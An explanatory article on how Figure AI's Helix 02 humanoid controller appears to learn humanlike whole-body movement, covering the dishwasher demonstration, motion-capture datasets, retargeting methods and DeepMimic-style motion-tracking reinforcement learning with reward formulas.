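# Human motion-capture training and humanlike movement in Figure AI's Helix 02

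## What did Helix 02 do in the kitchen?

Helix 02 is an AI model that controls a humanoid robot's whole body, from its head and fingers to its feet. Figure AI, a Californian robotics company, released it on 27 January 2026 with a video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. When its hands are full, the robot pushes a drawer shut with its hip and uses a foot to raise the dishwasher door. People often move like this in kitchens, but robots rarely do. The Decoder mentioned the hip in its headline, *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. In Futurism's *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well*, Tangermann took both movements as a sign that the model relied on "motion-captured training data", or recordings of how people move.

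### The four-minute task

The robot walks to the dishwasher, unloads the dishes, carries them across a full-sized kitchen and stacks them in cabinets. Then it reloads the dishwasher and starts it. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the post that accompanied the video, the task takes four minutes and involves 61 actions that mix walking and handling, or roughly one every four seconds. Figure does not list the actions or say what counts as one. The robot also passes objects from hand to hand and keeps its grip on them while it walks, and Figure says that it recovers from errors.

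Figure says the task involved no human intervention and no resets, meaning that nobody stopped to put the robot or the dishes back in position. It also says its videos are "fully autonomous, not teleoperated". In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely, often wearing trackers or a headset so that the robot copies their movements. Viewers can't always tell from a video whether a robot is being teleoperated. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged that one plant-watering clip from another company, 1X, did not appear to be autonomous.

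Figure believes that no humanoid robot had completed a longer or more complex task on its own. The Epoch AI survey, published two weeks later, lends this some support, as Rivière and Denain called Figure's dishwasher demonstration the most complete they had found. They say the robot moves glasses, bowls and plates, adds detergent and starts the wash, working roughly 40% slower than a person. It does not handle forks, knives or other small cutlery. The Decoder noted that the dishes were plastic and that Figure had not said how many attempts the footage took.

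### The company, the first Helix and the robot

Entrepreneur Brett Adcock founded Figure in 2022, and the company is based in San Jose (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*). It builds both the robots and the software that runs them. Its Series C funding exceeded $1 billion at a post-money valuation of $39 billion, which gives an idea of what investors expect from it (Intel Capital, *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation*).

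The first Helix, from February 2025, controlled only the upper body. Figure's *Helix* describes a model that used camera images and a conversational command such as "Pick up the ketchup" to move the wrists, fingers, torso and head, with 35 independent movements updated 200 times a second. Two robots running it put away groceries together. In September 2025 Figure showed that the same model could load a dishwasher. *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* explains that this is hard because the robot has to separate stacked dishes, turn them the right way round and fit them into a rack with about a centimetre to spare. The January video adds the rest of the kitchen, including everything between the cabinets and the dishwasher.

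Sources give the robot different names. Helix 02 is software, but Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, uses the name for the machine. Tangermann identifies it as Figure 02, the company's second-generation humanoid. Figure calls it only "A Figure robot" in its caption to the kitchen video.

The robot in the kitchen was probably Figure 03, the company's third generation. Figure lists palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors among Helix 02's inputs and describes both as new hardware from Figure 03. When it introduced that robot, Figure presented the redesigned hands and sensors as purpose-built for Helix. By January 2026, Figure was also phasing out the older model. Its *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* announced the retirement of the whole Figure 02 fleet after eleven months of work at a car plant, and 112.ua reproduces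 the company's message about the retirement from 19 November 2025. In March 2026, *Figure showcases Helix 02 powered humanoid robot cleaning a living room autonomously* (Folowosele, 2026) named Figure 03 as the robot in the next household video.

Futurism's version may come from the earlier dishwasher clip, which did show Figure 02. In *Humanoid Robot Autonomously Loads Dishes Into a Dishwasher Without Breaking Anything*, Dorn quotes the company's announcement of "F.02 loading the dishwasher autonomously". The kitchen video much more likely shows Figure 03, though this remains slightly uncertain without a plain statement from Figure.

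### Why walking and handling were separate

Lifting a plate changes a standing robot's balance, and taking a step changes its reach. Engineers long dealt with this by separating walking from handling objects. In the traditional arrangement, as Figure describes it, each task has its own controller, and a state machine (a program that moves through a fixed set of modes) switches between them, so the robot walks, stops, stabilises, reaches, grasps and then walks again. The switches are slow and fail easily when something in the scene shifts.

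Newer systems can move the arms and legs at the same time while still controlling them separately. *OpenHLM* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to build whole-body control, describes the usual method. The arms follow inverse kinematics, which calculates the shoulder, elbow and wrist angles needed to put the hand where it should go. A separate learned controller drives the legs and receives only instructions on where to walk and how high to hold the body, so the legs do the job of a wheeled base.

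Splitting control this way makes training easier. A humanoid has dozens of joints, and a controller that must learn to use all of them at once faces an enormous number of possible movements. *PILOT* (2026) says the split makes training more efficient, and *ULC* (2025) says it reduces complexity, though both papers propose alternatives. *FORGE* (2026), which presents another controller design, says the split keeps the walk stable. The drawback is that the two halves may work towards conflicting objectives, which makes them harder to coordinate. *CHAMP* (November 2026) still lists recent systems in which a locomotion controller runs the legs, leaving the network in charge of the task with little direct control over them.

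For a hip or a foot, the problem is more basic than poor coordination, because the controller may have no command for the movement. *ULC*, for example, proposes a single controller for the whole body, but its commands cover only forward and sideways walking speed, turning speed, body height, torso angles and arm joint positions. No combination of these would make the robot raise its right foot and push up on the door.

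Hu and colleagues measured the practical effect of such a gap. One of their tasks required a humanoid to open a rubbish bin by pressing its pedal with a foot. They compared several control methods, collecting 40 demonstrations for each feasible task with each method, training a network on each set and averaging its progress over five runs. The split controller could not attempt the bin task because it could not command the foot. A network trained with an interface that exposed every joint averaged 85% progress on the same task.

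The gait also differed. In a task that involved walking up to a table and placing a cola can, the split controller averaged 42 steps and the whole-body version 12. The split controller scored higher on a shelf task that required squatting, 93% to 80%, but that gap means little with only five runs each. It has a command for changing body height, which squatting requires.

Robots have also used only their hands to handle objects for reasons unrelated to their legs. *TACT* (Murooka, Hoshi and colleagues, 2025), a study of a humanoid that holds objects against its chest and arms, gives two. Robots usually measure the force of an object through sensors in the wrist, so contact anywhere else goes unmeasured. The equations that describe a robot's motion also stay simple if its designers decide beforehand where it may touch things. When a robot presses its hip against a drawer, the drawer pushes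 back at a point that usually has no force sensor and that the equations leave out.

*Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation*, a January 2025 survey by Gu, Li and colleagues, contrasts people, who might hold a door open with an elbow or a hip, with robots that are allowed to touch things only with their fingertips and soles. It reported that the general ability to manipulate things with any part of the body had yet to be developed. A year later, Helix 02 shut a drawer with its hip. This does not necessarily mean it has that general ability, but many control systems could not even represent such a movement.

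### How a robot can learn from people

Helix 02 walks and reaches using policies rather than hand-written rules. A policy maps what the robot senses to what it does next, and here it is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training. The robot senses through cameras, touch sensors and proprioception, which is its sense of its own joints, similar to a person's ability to tell with closed eyes whether a knee is bent.

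One way to train a policy, the network that controls the robot, is by demonstration. A person teleoperates the robot through the task many times while the robot records its camera images and movements, and the network learns to do what the person did in similar situations. Figure trained the first Helix on about 500 hours of these recordings.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error and does not require a demonstration. The policy tries an action, the result raises or lowers a numerical score (the reward), and training adjusts the policy towards whatever scored well. A policy that is just learning to walk mostly falls over, which is expensive with a real humanoid, so researchers usually run the trials in a physics simulation and transfer the finished policy to the robot. Gu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning without any demonstration data is often prohibitively inefficient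 for a robot with this many joints, particularly when rewards are rare. Recordings of people can help by giving the policy a movement to aim for at every instant.

Motion capture uses markers, worn sensors or cameras to record the positions or angles of a person's joints over time, producing something like a moving stick figure. Journalists have used the term for Figure's training material, but the company calls it "human motion data" and does not say in its launch post how it made the recordings.

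The term "motion capture" can mislead because motion capture is also used for teleoperation. Hu and colleagues put their operator in a motion-capture suit and had the robot copy each joint live, so they recorded a robot doing a particular task in a particular room. A library of human movement for reinforcement learning need not contain a robot, a dishwasher or even a kitchen. Both kinds of data begin with a person moving and could make a robot look human, but a robot learns different things from them.

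Helix 02 has three layers. System 2 (S2), the slowest, interprets the scene and instructions such as "Carry the bowls to the counter" and passes goals to the layer below. System 1 (S1) turns camera images, touch and proprioception into target positions for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 (S0), which is new in Helix 02, runs 1,000 times a second, moving the joints to those targets and keeping the robot balanced. It was trained in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data.

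Figure writes that S0 enabled all the results in its launch post, including those in the kitchen. S0 receives information about the robot's joints and body motion but no camera images, so it has no information about whether a drawer is open or the robot's hands are full. Another part of Helix 02 had to determine when to use the hip. The press understandably attributed the robot's use of its hip and foot to the recordings of people, but S0's lack of camera input raises the question of which parts of the behaviour those recordings supplied.

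## How are recordings of people turned into movements for a robot?

Figure has published very little about what the recordings used to train S0 contained. Its launch post describes the training data as "Over 1,000 hours of joint-level retargeted human motion data". Retargeting converts a person's movement into one that a robot with different proportions and joints could make. "Joint-level" suggests that the data gives an angle for each of the robot's joints at every instant, rather than only positions for its hands and feet.

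Figure calls the collection large and diverse, but its post does not specify the recording method, who moved, what they were doing or whether anyone recorded the objects they touched. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), about an earlier walking controller, describes rewarding the robot for imitating "human walking reference trajectories" but does not give their source. The company does not appear to have named a source for either set of data since.

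Figure also collects video of people. Its *Project Go-Big* describes training Helix on first-person video, and its *Introducing Index* reports more than 16 million uploads to a later collection. First-person video is an unlikely source for S0's data, because a head-mounted camera mostly films the wearer's hands and rarely shows their hips.

### Recording a moving body

The most accurate common method uses reflective markers. Cameras around a room film each marker from several angles, and software calculates the marker's position from where the cameras' lines of sight meet. Ohio State University's motion-capture lab has 12 cameras and uses markers 3 to 24 mm across, according to ACCAD's *MoCap System and Data*. Commercial studios can have many more cameras. The vendor Uthana advertises recordings from a 120-camera system on its page *human motion data for robotics*.

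*HiPHI* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports tracking markers to within a millimetre. Joint positions are less certain because the markers sit on the skin or clothing over the joints. Software therefore estimates the pose by fitting a model of a human body to the markers. The method in *AMASS* (Mahmood, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2019) first uses 12 frames to estimate the person's body shape and where the markers sit on it, then keeps both fixed while it finds the pose in every frame. Marker-based recording requires performers to come to a studio with calibrated cameras, and furniture can hide the markers from those cameras.

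A person can wear a set of inertial sensors, each containing an accelerometer and a gyroscope, in an ordinary kitchen instead of a studio. The sensors measure rotation well but do not measure position directly, so software must calculate it by adding up accelerations over time. An uncorrected error of 0.01 m/s² would put the wearer 18 metres out of place after a minute. The software corrects for such errors, for example by assuming that a planted foot is not moving.

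Video is the cheapest source of motion data and by far the easiest to collect. A network estimates the person's pose from the image and has to guess the position of any limb that is out of view, but the results can still be good enough to train a robot. Experiential Technologies' *G1 Moves* (2026) used markerless capture or single-camera footage to make 60 clips, about 30 minutes in all, for the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 m tall. *G1 Moves* includes a trained policy for every clip.

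Video-based motion tends to be rougher. Ji and colleagues compared datasets by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The most abrupt 5% of movement exceeded 709 m/s³ in the video-based Motion-X++, against 174 in their own marker recordings and 529 in AMASS, a collection of older marker recordings. The cameras may not explain the whole gap, because faster movements also raise jerk. The comparison also favors the team's own dataset, and most of the team work for Noitom Robotics, the motion-capture company behind it.

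### How much is 1,000 hours?

AMASS, a public collection widely used by researchers, merges 15 marker-based datasets into one format. The original release had 42 hours of movement from 346 people, and by 2024 it had grown to more than 50 hours and 480 people, according to *HUMOS* (2024). LAFAN1, a public collection made for animation, has only 4.6 hours of movement but includes running, dancing and martial arts.

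One of AMASS's sources is the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's KIT Whole-Body Human Motion Database, which has thousands of entries. Some show movements close to what Helix 02 does. In one, a person at a kitchen sideboard lifts some apple juice with the left hand, passes it to the right and pours it into a cup.

Two much larger collections appeared in 2026. Bones Studio's *BONES-SEED* has about 288 hours from 522 performers, and HiPHI has 617.5 hours from 132. About half of each collection is mirror images, made by software that swaps left and right. Mirroring doubles a dataset without further recording, and Figure doesn't say whether its total includes mirrored data. If it does, the company may have recorded closer to 500 hours.

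The number of frames depends on how often the system samples the movement. HiPHI's 200 million frames were recorded at 90 frames a second. At that rate, 1,000 hours would give 324 million frames. The table converts everything to 30 frames a second.

| Collection | Hours | Frames at 30 per second | Object movement recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's data for S0 | over 1,000 | over 108 million | not disclosed |
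| HiPHI | 617.5 | 66.7 million | for 245.7 hours |
| BONES-SEED | 288 | 31.1 million | no |
| AMASS (2019 release) | 42 | 4.5 million | no |
| OMOMO | 9.8 | 1.1 million | yes |
| LAFAN1 | 4.6 | 0.5 million | no |

The public collections in the table total less than 1,000 hours, and the largest, HiPHI, came too late for Helix 02. Noitom released it in August 2026, as eWeek's *Noitom Releases 617-Hour HiPHI Motion Dataset for Humanoid AI Research* (2026) reported. Figure therefore almost certainly had another source. It could have recorded people itself, licensed recordings, estimated poses from video or generated variations on existing clips. Private collections can be larger than public ones. NVIDIA's *Training Data* describes the public BONES-SEED collection as a large subset of the data used to train SONIC, the company's own whole-body controller.

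### Fitting the movement to the robot

A robot can't directly copy a person's joint angles. A human shoulder can rotate in any direction, while each motor in most humanoids turns about a single axis. The robot's limbs also differ in length, and its joints stop at different points. *Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, General Motion Retargeting (GMR), that deals with these differences one at a time.

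A person first lists which parts of the two bodies correspond, such as the left foot and left foot, and lines up both bodies in a resting pose. The program then scales the recording to the robot's size:

$$p_b^{\text{target}} = k_b\,(p_b - p_{\text{root}}) + k_{\text{root}}\,p_{\text{root}}$$

Here $p_b$ is the recorded position of body part $b$, and $p_{\text{root}}$ is the position of the root, normally the pelvis. The factor $k_b$ scales the distance between that part and the root, and $k_{\text{root}}$ scales the root's path through the room. $p_b^{\text{target}}$ is where the robot's corresponding part should go.

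Next, the program looks for a robot pose that comes as close as possible to these targets. Leaving aside the way GMR splits the calculation into stages, it solves this problem for each frame:

$$\min_q \sum_b \left( w_b^p \left\lVert p_b^{\text{target}} - p_b(q) \right\rVert^2 + w_b^R \left\lVert R_b^{\text{human}} \ominus R_b(q) \right\rVert^2 \right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q^- \le q \le q^+$$

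The pose $q$ consists of the pelvis's position and orientation plus every joint angle. In that pose, body part $b$ has position $p_b(q)$ and orientation $R_b(q)$, while $R_b^{\text{human}}$ is the orientation in the recording. The symbol $\ominus$ means the rotation from one orientation to the other. The weights $w_b^p$ and $w_b^R$ set how much each error matters, and $q^-$ and $q^+$ are the robot's joint limits.

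GMR works in two stages because a search that starts far from the answer can settle on a poor pose. The first stage matches the orientation of every body part but the positions of only the hands and feet. The second starts from that result and adds the remaining positions. The search for each new frame starts from the previous frame's pose, which helps keep the movement continuous. Some methods instead train a network to do the conversion, including *SMR* (2026), which is designed for streamed motion.

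### A step with shorter legs

Suppose a person's legs measure 90 cm from hip to ankle and the robot's measure 72 cm, so every scaling factor is 0.8. The person plants a foot 35 cm in front of the hips, then walks forward until the foot is 35 cm behind them. The hips have moved 70 cm and the foot has stayed in place.

After scaling, the robot's foot starts 28 cm in front of its hips and finishes 28 cm behind them, while the hips move 56 cm. The foot therefore stays in place on the floor, 28 cm ahead of where the hips started. If the program had scaled the legs but left the hips' path at 70 cm, the foot would have finished 42 cm ahead of that point, sliding 14 cm along the floor. Araújo and colleagues found that scaling the hips' path by the same factor in every direction was crucial to avoiding such slides.

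Copying the person's hip height can cause the same kind of error. At either end of the step, when the leg is straight, the person's hips are about 83 cm above the ankle, while the robot's should be about 66 cm above its ankle. A program that copied the leg angles but kept the hips at their recorded height would leave the robot's foot about 17 cm off the ground.

Joint limits can make an exact match impossible. When the foot is behind the hips, the leg leans forward by about 23°, and the ankle has to bend that far to keep the foot flat. If the robot's ankle can bend only 20° and the hips are held in place, the program could tip the foot by 3°, or keep it flat and miss its target by nearly 4 cm. The choice depends on the weights in the formula.

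After converting a clip, GMR finds the lowest point any part of the robot reaches and shifts the entire clip so that this point rests on the floor. This works well when the height is wrong by a constant amount, but if one foot dips through the floor for a moment, the correction lifts the robot for the rest of the clip too. Araújo and colleagues found that a similar correction in an older method, PHC, left the robot floating by 30 cm or more in some clips. GMR's formula also has no term that stops the legs from passing through each other or keeps a planted foot still.

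### What retargeting errors do to the controller

A converted movement may show the robot sinking into the floor or pushing one leg through the other, which a real robot can't do. Training can sometimes make up for such errors, because the policy practises in a simulator that enforces physics and can learn a physically possible version of the movement. Araújo and colleagues tested how far training can make up for them. They took 21 movements from LAFAN1, lasting from 5 seconds to about 2 minutes, and converted them for the G1 with PHC, GMR and a third open method, ProtoMotions. They also used versions that Unitree, the robot's maker, had produced with its own unpublished method.

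The researchers trained a separate policy on every version of every movement, using the same method each time and without adjusting the rewards to compensate for bad references. They ran each policy 100 times in the simulator where it had trained, thousands more times with varied physical conditions, and 100 times in a second simulator that imitated the delays and sensor noise of a real robot. A run counted as a success only if the robot reached the end of the movement without straying too far from the reference in height or orientation.

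For 14 of the 21 movements, the choice of method hardly mattered, with success rates above 98% for all four. The other seven varied much more, and the worst results in the second simulator matched visible faults in the references:

| Movement | Fault in the reference | Success with that reference | Success with Unitree's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long dances | PHC put the robot below the floor, by 60 cm in one case | 0% | 100% |
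| Stop-and-go run | ProtoMotions made the legs pass through each other | 26% | 100% |
| Another dance | GMR made the waist angle jump suddenly | 51% | 100% |

A policy trained on PHC's version of another two-minute dance succeeded in 99% of runs, so length alone did not explain the failures. Some failures were caused by the clip's starting pose rather than the conversion. The robot always began in its default stance and could fall immediately if the clip's first pose was hard to reach from there. For one turning movement, starting the clip 49 frames later raised PHC's success rate from 14% to 100%.

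A policy could also reach the end of a movement while following the person loosely. The typical position error was 112 mm with PHC's references, 91 mm with GMR's and 73 mm with Unitree's. In a separate study, 20 people compared short clips with the original movement and found GMR's versions more faithful than those from PHC or ProtoMotions. Poor retargeting can therefore make a movement look less human before training begins.

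The results suggest that most ordinary movements remain usable after a mediocre conversion, at least for this robot, but that a few bad seconds can ruin a clip. Since 1,000 hours is far too much to check by eye, Figure probably relied on automatic filtering or a very good conversion method. Apart from one cartwheel, the experiment also excluded movements in which anything but the feet touched the surroundings, and those matter most for the kitchen video.

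### Losing the drawer

A recording of a person's movement does not include whatever the person was touching. Ji and colleagues give the example of "a person sitting in the air", because the system did not record the chair. AMASS has many clips of people on chairs, stairs and platforms that were not recorded. *HUMOS* removed those in which the lowest part of the body was more than 25 cm above the floor in at least five frames.

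A filter like that would not remove a clip of someone closing a drawer with their hip, because the person has at least one foot on the floor the whole time. The clip would not include the drawer, so it would show only a sideways sway that stops for no apparent reason. A controller could still learn from it how people shift their weight and swing their pelvis.

Scaling can misplace the robot's movements even when the drawer is in the recording, because the kitchen stays the same size. If a person's hip touches a drawer 85 cm above the floor, the 0.8 scaling from the earlier example would put the robot's hip at 68 cm, where it might hit the drawer below. The program needs to preserve the hip's position relative to the drawer, which matching the body alone does not do.

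Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniRetarget*, address this by treating the body and its surroundings as one shape. They place points on the person's main joints and on the surfaces of the object and the ground, then connect neighbouring points into a mesh. For each point $p_i$, the program calculates its offset from the average of its neighbours:

$$L(p_i) = p_i - \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j} p_j$$

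where the sum covers the $n_i$ points connected to $p_i$. The program then looks for the robot pose that changes these offsets as little as possible. A hand that was against the side of a box has neighbours on the box, so moving it away would change its offset and count as an error. The program can repeat the calculation with the box in a new place or at a different size, turning one recording into many.

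OmniRetarget also handles the repairs differently, by building them into the search as rules that every pose must satisfy. Bodies may not overlap, joints may not exceed their angle or speed limits, and a planted foot must stay where it was in the previous frame. A foot counts as planted when its horizontal speed in the recording is below 1 cm/s.

Yang and colleagues compared OmniRetarget with PHC, GMR and VideoMimic, which discourages overlaps and sliding without forbidding them. Their box-carrying clips came from OMOMO. *IMU4D* (2026) describes OMOMO as recordings of 17 people handling 15 large household objects, with 12 cameras capturing both person and object. GMR kept the hands in contact with the box for 99% of the intended time, compared with 96% for OmniRetarget, but GMR often did so by putting the hands inside the box. The deepest overlaps averaged 8.5 cm with GMR and 1.3 cm with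 OmniRetarget.

Policies trained on these references succeeded 82% of the time with OmniRetarget, 71% with PHC, 51% with GMR and 4% with VideoMimic. For climbing and other movements over terrain, OmniRetarget reached 95% and GMR, the next best, reached 79%. On flat ground with no objects, policies trained on OmniRetarget's and Unitree's versions both succeeded every time, so OmniRetarget's advantage came from how it handles contact. The method also worked on a real G1, which carried a 4.6 kg chair to a platform and used it as a step to climb up.

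The contact scores covered only hands, toes and heels. The method could in principle preserve contact at a hip, but the researchers did not report testing this. The method also needs the object's position, and even a recording that includes this may not include force measurements. HiPHI, for example, records people pushing, leaning on and carrying real objects, but not how hard they pressed. If Figure recorded only bodies, its retargeting software would have had to estimate where any drawer was.

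## How does a simulated robot learn to move like the recordings?

A retargeted recording gives the robot's pose at every instant but contains no forces. A person's muscles hold them up and push them forwards as they step, and a robot with a different weight needs different forces to make the same movement. If the motors only played back the recorded joint angles, the robot would soon fall over, because nothing would correct for a foot that lands slightly early.

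Motion tracking uses reinforcement learning to find the forces that reproduce recorded movements. A policy practises the movements in a simulator with gravity, friction and contact, and earns more reward the closer the robot stays to the recording. Figure says S0 learned by tracking human motion but has not published the procedure. The standard version comes from computer animation, where *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) used it to train simulated characters to walk, dance and do backflips. Robotics papers such as *InterReal* (2026) still describe much the same method.

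### Practising a clip

In most of the DeepMimic experiments, each policy learned a single clip of between half a second and five seconds. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a random moment in the clip and puts the simulated robot in the pose for that moment.
2. The policy receives the robot's current state and outputs a target angle for each joint. DeepMimic's policies did this 30 times a second.
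3. The simulator calculates how the robot moves, and a formula scores how closely the result matches the recording.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until time runs out or the robot falls. A fall ends the attempt, and the robot earns nothing for the time that was left.
5. After many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the network to favour the actions that worked better than expected. The program then starts again.

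In step 2 the policy chooses angles, and a simple controller at each joint converts them into torque, or turning force:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q^{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's current angle and $\dot q$ is its speed. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second term damps the movement. The constants $k_p$ and $k_d$ set the strength of each.

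A spring exerts no force once it reaches its target, so the policy can't simply output the recorded angles. Suppose a bent knee needs 40 newton-metres of torque to hold the robot up, and $k_p$ is 200 newton-metres per radian. The policy then has to set a target 0.2 radians, or about 11°, straighter than the recorded knee angle. It learns through practice how far beyond each recorded angle to aim.

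The policy also adds a little random noise to its actions, so it keeps trying variations. To judge a variation, the algorithm compares the reward that followed with the reward that a second network had predicted:

$$A_t = R_t - V(s_t)$$

$R_t$ is the total reward from moment $t$ onwards, with later rewards counting slightly less, and $V(s_t)$ is the prediction for the robot's state $s_t$. If the second network predicted 12 and a slightly longer stride led to 14, the advantage $A_t$ is 2. The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

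$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,A_t\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of choosing action $a_t$ in that state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many attempts. In practice, the longer stride becomes more likely, while an action with a negative advantage becomes less likely. DeepMimic used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits how much a single update can change the policy.

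Peng and colleagues tested how much the random starting poses and the early endings mattered by removing each in turn. The scores below run from 0 to 1:

| Movement | Full method | Same starting pose every time | No early ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Sideflip | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Spinning kick | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Without early endings, a character could fall over and still earn some reward by miming the movement on the ground. Random starts helped with the backflip because jumping earns more reward only if the policy can already land. A policy that always started from the same pose never learned to flip and made a small backward hop instead, though it scored nearly as high as one trained with random starts. Removing either early endings or random starts hardly affected walking. Most results came from a single training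 run, so small differences mean little.

### Scoring the match

The DeepMimic reward combines four scores, each of which is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the error grows:

$$r = 0.65\,r^{\text{pose}} + 0.1\,r^{\text{velocity}} + 0.15\,r^{\text{hands, feet}} + 0.1\,r^{\text{centre}}$$

$$r^{\text{pose}} = \exp\Big(-2\sum_j \lVert \hat q_j \ominus q_j \rVert^2\Big)$$

$$r^{\text{velocity}} = \exp\Big(-0.1\sum_j \lVert \hat{\dot q}_j - \dot q_j \rVert^2\Big)$$

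$$r^{\text{hands, feet}} = \exp\Big(-40\sum_e \lVert \hat p_e - p_e \rVert^2\Big)$$

$$r^{\text{centre}} = \exp\big(-10\,\lVert \hat p_c - p_c \rVert^2\big)$$

A hat marks a value from the recording. The first two scores add up the errors in the rotation and speed of every joint $j$, in radians and radians per second. The third compares the positions of the hands and feet, $p_e$, and the fourth compares the position of the body's centre of mass, $p_c$, both in metres.

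DeepMimic's human character has 12 joints. If each is 5° off, or 0.087 radians, the squared errors add up to 0.091, and the pose score is $\exp(-2 \times 0.091) = 0.83$. The table gives the full reward for a small and a large set of errors:

| Part of the reward | Weight | Small error | Score | Large error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rotations | 0.65 | 5° at each joint | 0.83 | 20° at each joint | 0.05 |
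| Joint speeds | 0.10 | 0.3 rad/s at each joint | 0.90 | 1.5 rad/s at each joint | 0.07 |
| Hands and feet | 0.15 | 3 cm each | 0.87 | 15 cm each | 0.03 |
| Centre of mass | 0.10 | 2 cm | 1.00 | 15 cm | 0.80 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.86 | | 0.13 |

Because the formula squares the errors, one badly placed joint can lower the score more than many slightly misplaced ones. A single joint that is 20° off lowers the pose score to 0.78, while having all 12 joints 5° off lowers it only to 0.83. The policy therefore scores higher by keeping the whole body close to the recording than by matching most of it and leaving one knee far off.

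The formula gives little guidance when the robot is far from the recording. If the joint errors in the right-hand column doubled to 40°, the pose score would drop from 0.05 to almost zero, which changes the total by only about 0.03. A policy with errors that large can improve a lot while its score hardly rises. *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) addresses this by starting with a more forgiving formula and tightening it as training goes on. This is particularly useful with a large collection of recordings, since the policy gets fewer attempts at each movement.

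Newer trackers keep the general form. *HuMiT* (2026), which trains a controller for teleoperation, also adds up exponential scores for errors in position, rotation and speed, and combines them with penalties that regularise the movement.

### One reward for many movements

Without recordings, engineers have to write a formula that rewards good movement. For a walking humanoid, Toyota's *Work on Humanoid Robots and Reinforcement Learning* mentions a bonus for staying near a target speed and a penalty for a slipping foot. With rewards like these, thousands of simulated robots learned to balance and walk within one or two hours. Crouching would need another reward, perhaps for the height of the hips, and reaching would need one for the distance between hand and object. If the robot had to crouch and reach at the same time, engineers would also have to decide how much weight to give each reward.

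Figure says it avoided engineering separate rewards for walking, turning, crouching and reaching. In motion tracking, the same formula scores clips of all these movements. *CLOT* (2026) likewise describes tracking as an alternative to "exhaustive reward engineering". Some hand-tuning remains, since Peng and colleagues chose their four weights by hand and acknowledged that the choice needs some care. But they used the same weights for a walk and a cartwheel, and it would be very hard to cover both with a formula based on walking speed.

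A formula for a task also leaves the style open. For walking in a given direction, Peng and colleagues used this reward:

$$r = \exp\left(-2.5\,\max(0,\, v^* - v)^2\right)$$

Here $v^*$ is the target speed and $v$ is the character's actual speed in that direction. With a target of 1 m/s, a character moving at 0.6 m/s scores 0.67. One that reaches 1 m/s scores 1, whether it strides, shuffles or hops. Peng and colleagues combined such a reward with the imitation reward, so a hopping character would lose the imitation reward at every step.

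DeepMimic also reports results from training with only one of the two rewards. In one task, the character had to hit a target with a ball, and the recording showed a baseball pitch. A policy trained only with the reward for hitting the target succeeded in 93% of 100 trials, but it ran at the target with the ball. A policy trained only with the imitation reward pitched like a person but hit the target in 5% of trials. A policy trained with both rewards threw the ball and hit the target in 75% of trials.

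The other task was to hit a target with a spinning kick. The success rate was 55% with the task reward alone, 19% with imitation alone and 99% with both. Adding imitation to the task reward made this task much easier but the first one harder. In both tasks the recording supplied the style, but copying it was rarely enough to hit the target.

### Learning to balance

None of the four scores in the DeepMimic reward measures balance, but the policy learns to balance because a character that falls can't match the rest of the recording. In a ten-second attempt with 30 rewards a second, a character that falls after two seconds misses 240 of the 300 rewards. An awkward step that prevents the fall reduces the total far less.

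The resulting policies can recover from disturbances absent from the recordings. Peng and colleagues pushed a walking character's pelvis for a fifth of a second, increasing the force until it fell. Although training had included no pushes, the character withstood up to 240 newtons forwards and 300 sideways. It weighs 45 kg, and the forward push would change the speed of a freely moving body of that weight by about 1.1 m/s. Peng and colleagues suspect that random noise in the policy's actions helped, because it forced the policy to keep correcting small mistakes.

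A robot can learn to balance without human recordings, though. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a controller that keeps the company's humanoid, Digit, upright while it walks and lifts heavy objects. The controller learned from random targets for the hands and torso. Agility chose random targets because recordings of people contain many examples of some hand positions and few of others, particularly at the edges of the robot's reach. S0 could probably have learned to balance without human data too, so the recordings likely matter most for how the robot moves while balancing.

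### What is known about S0

Peng and colleagues trained a separate policy for most skills, often for several days each, and did not show that their methods for combining clips would work with a large library. Figure trained S0 as a single network on more than 1,000 hours of movement. Other groups have also trained single trackers on large collections.

S0 has 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. DeepMimic's policy for its human character had about 750,000, judging by its layer sizes, and Agility's controller has fewer than a million. S0 is still small enough to run 1,000 times a second, so it has one millisecond to turn S1's targets and the robot's joint and body motion into motor commands. If the network uses every parameter once per pass, it performs about 20 billion multiplications and additions a second, a modest load for a modern graphics processor.

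Figure does not say whether S0 outputs torques or, like DeepMimic, target angles. If it outputs target angles, a separate controller in each joint would still handle the fastest corrections, leaving less of the control to the network.

Training took place entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. Each environment is a separate simulated world with its own copy of the robot, and different copies can practise different movements. All the copies use the same policy, and the training algorithm updates it using their combined experience.

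If the simulation runs at real-time speed, S0's 200,000 simulated robots together collect about 56 hours of experience every second, or nearly 550 years every day. At that rate, they could go through 1,000 hours of recordings once in 18 seconds. DeepMimic's walking policy needed 61 million actions, equivalent to about 565 hours of practice, which S0's robots could collect in roughly ten seconds.

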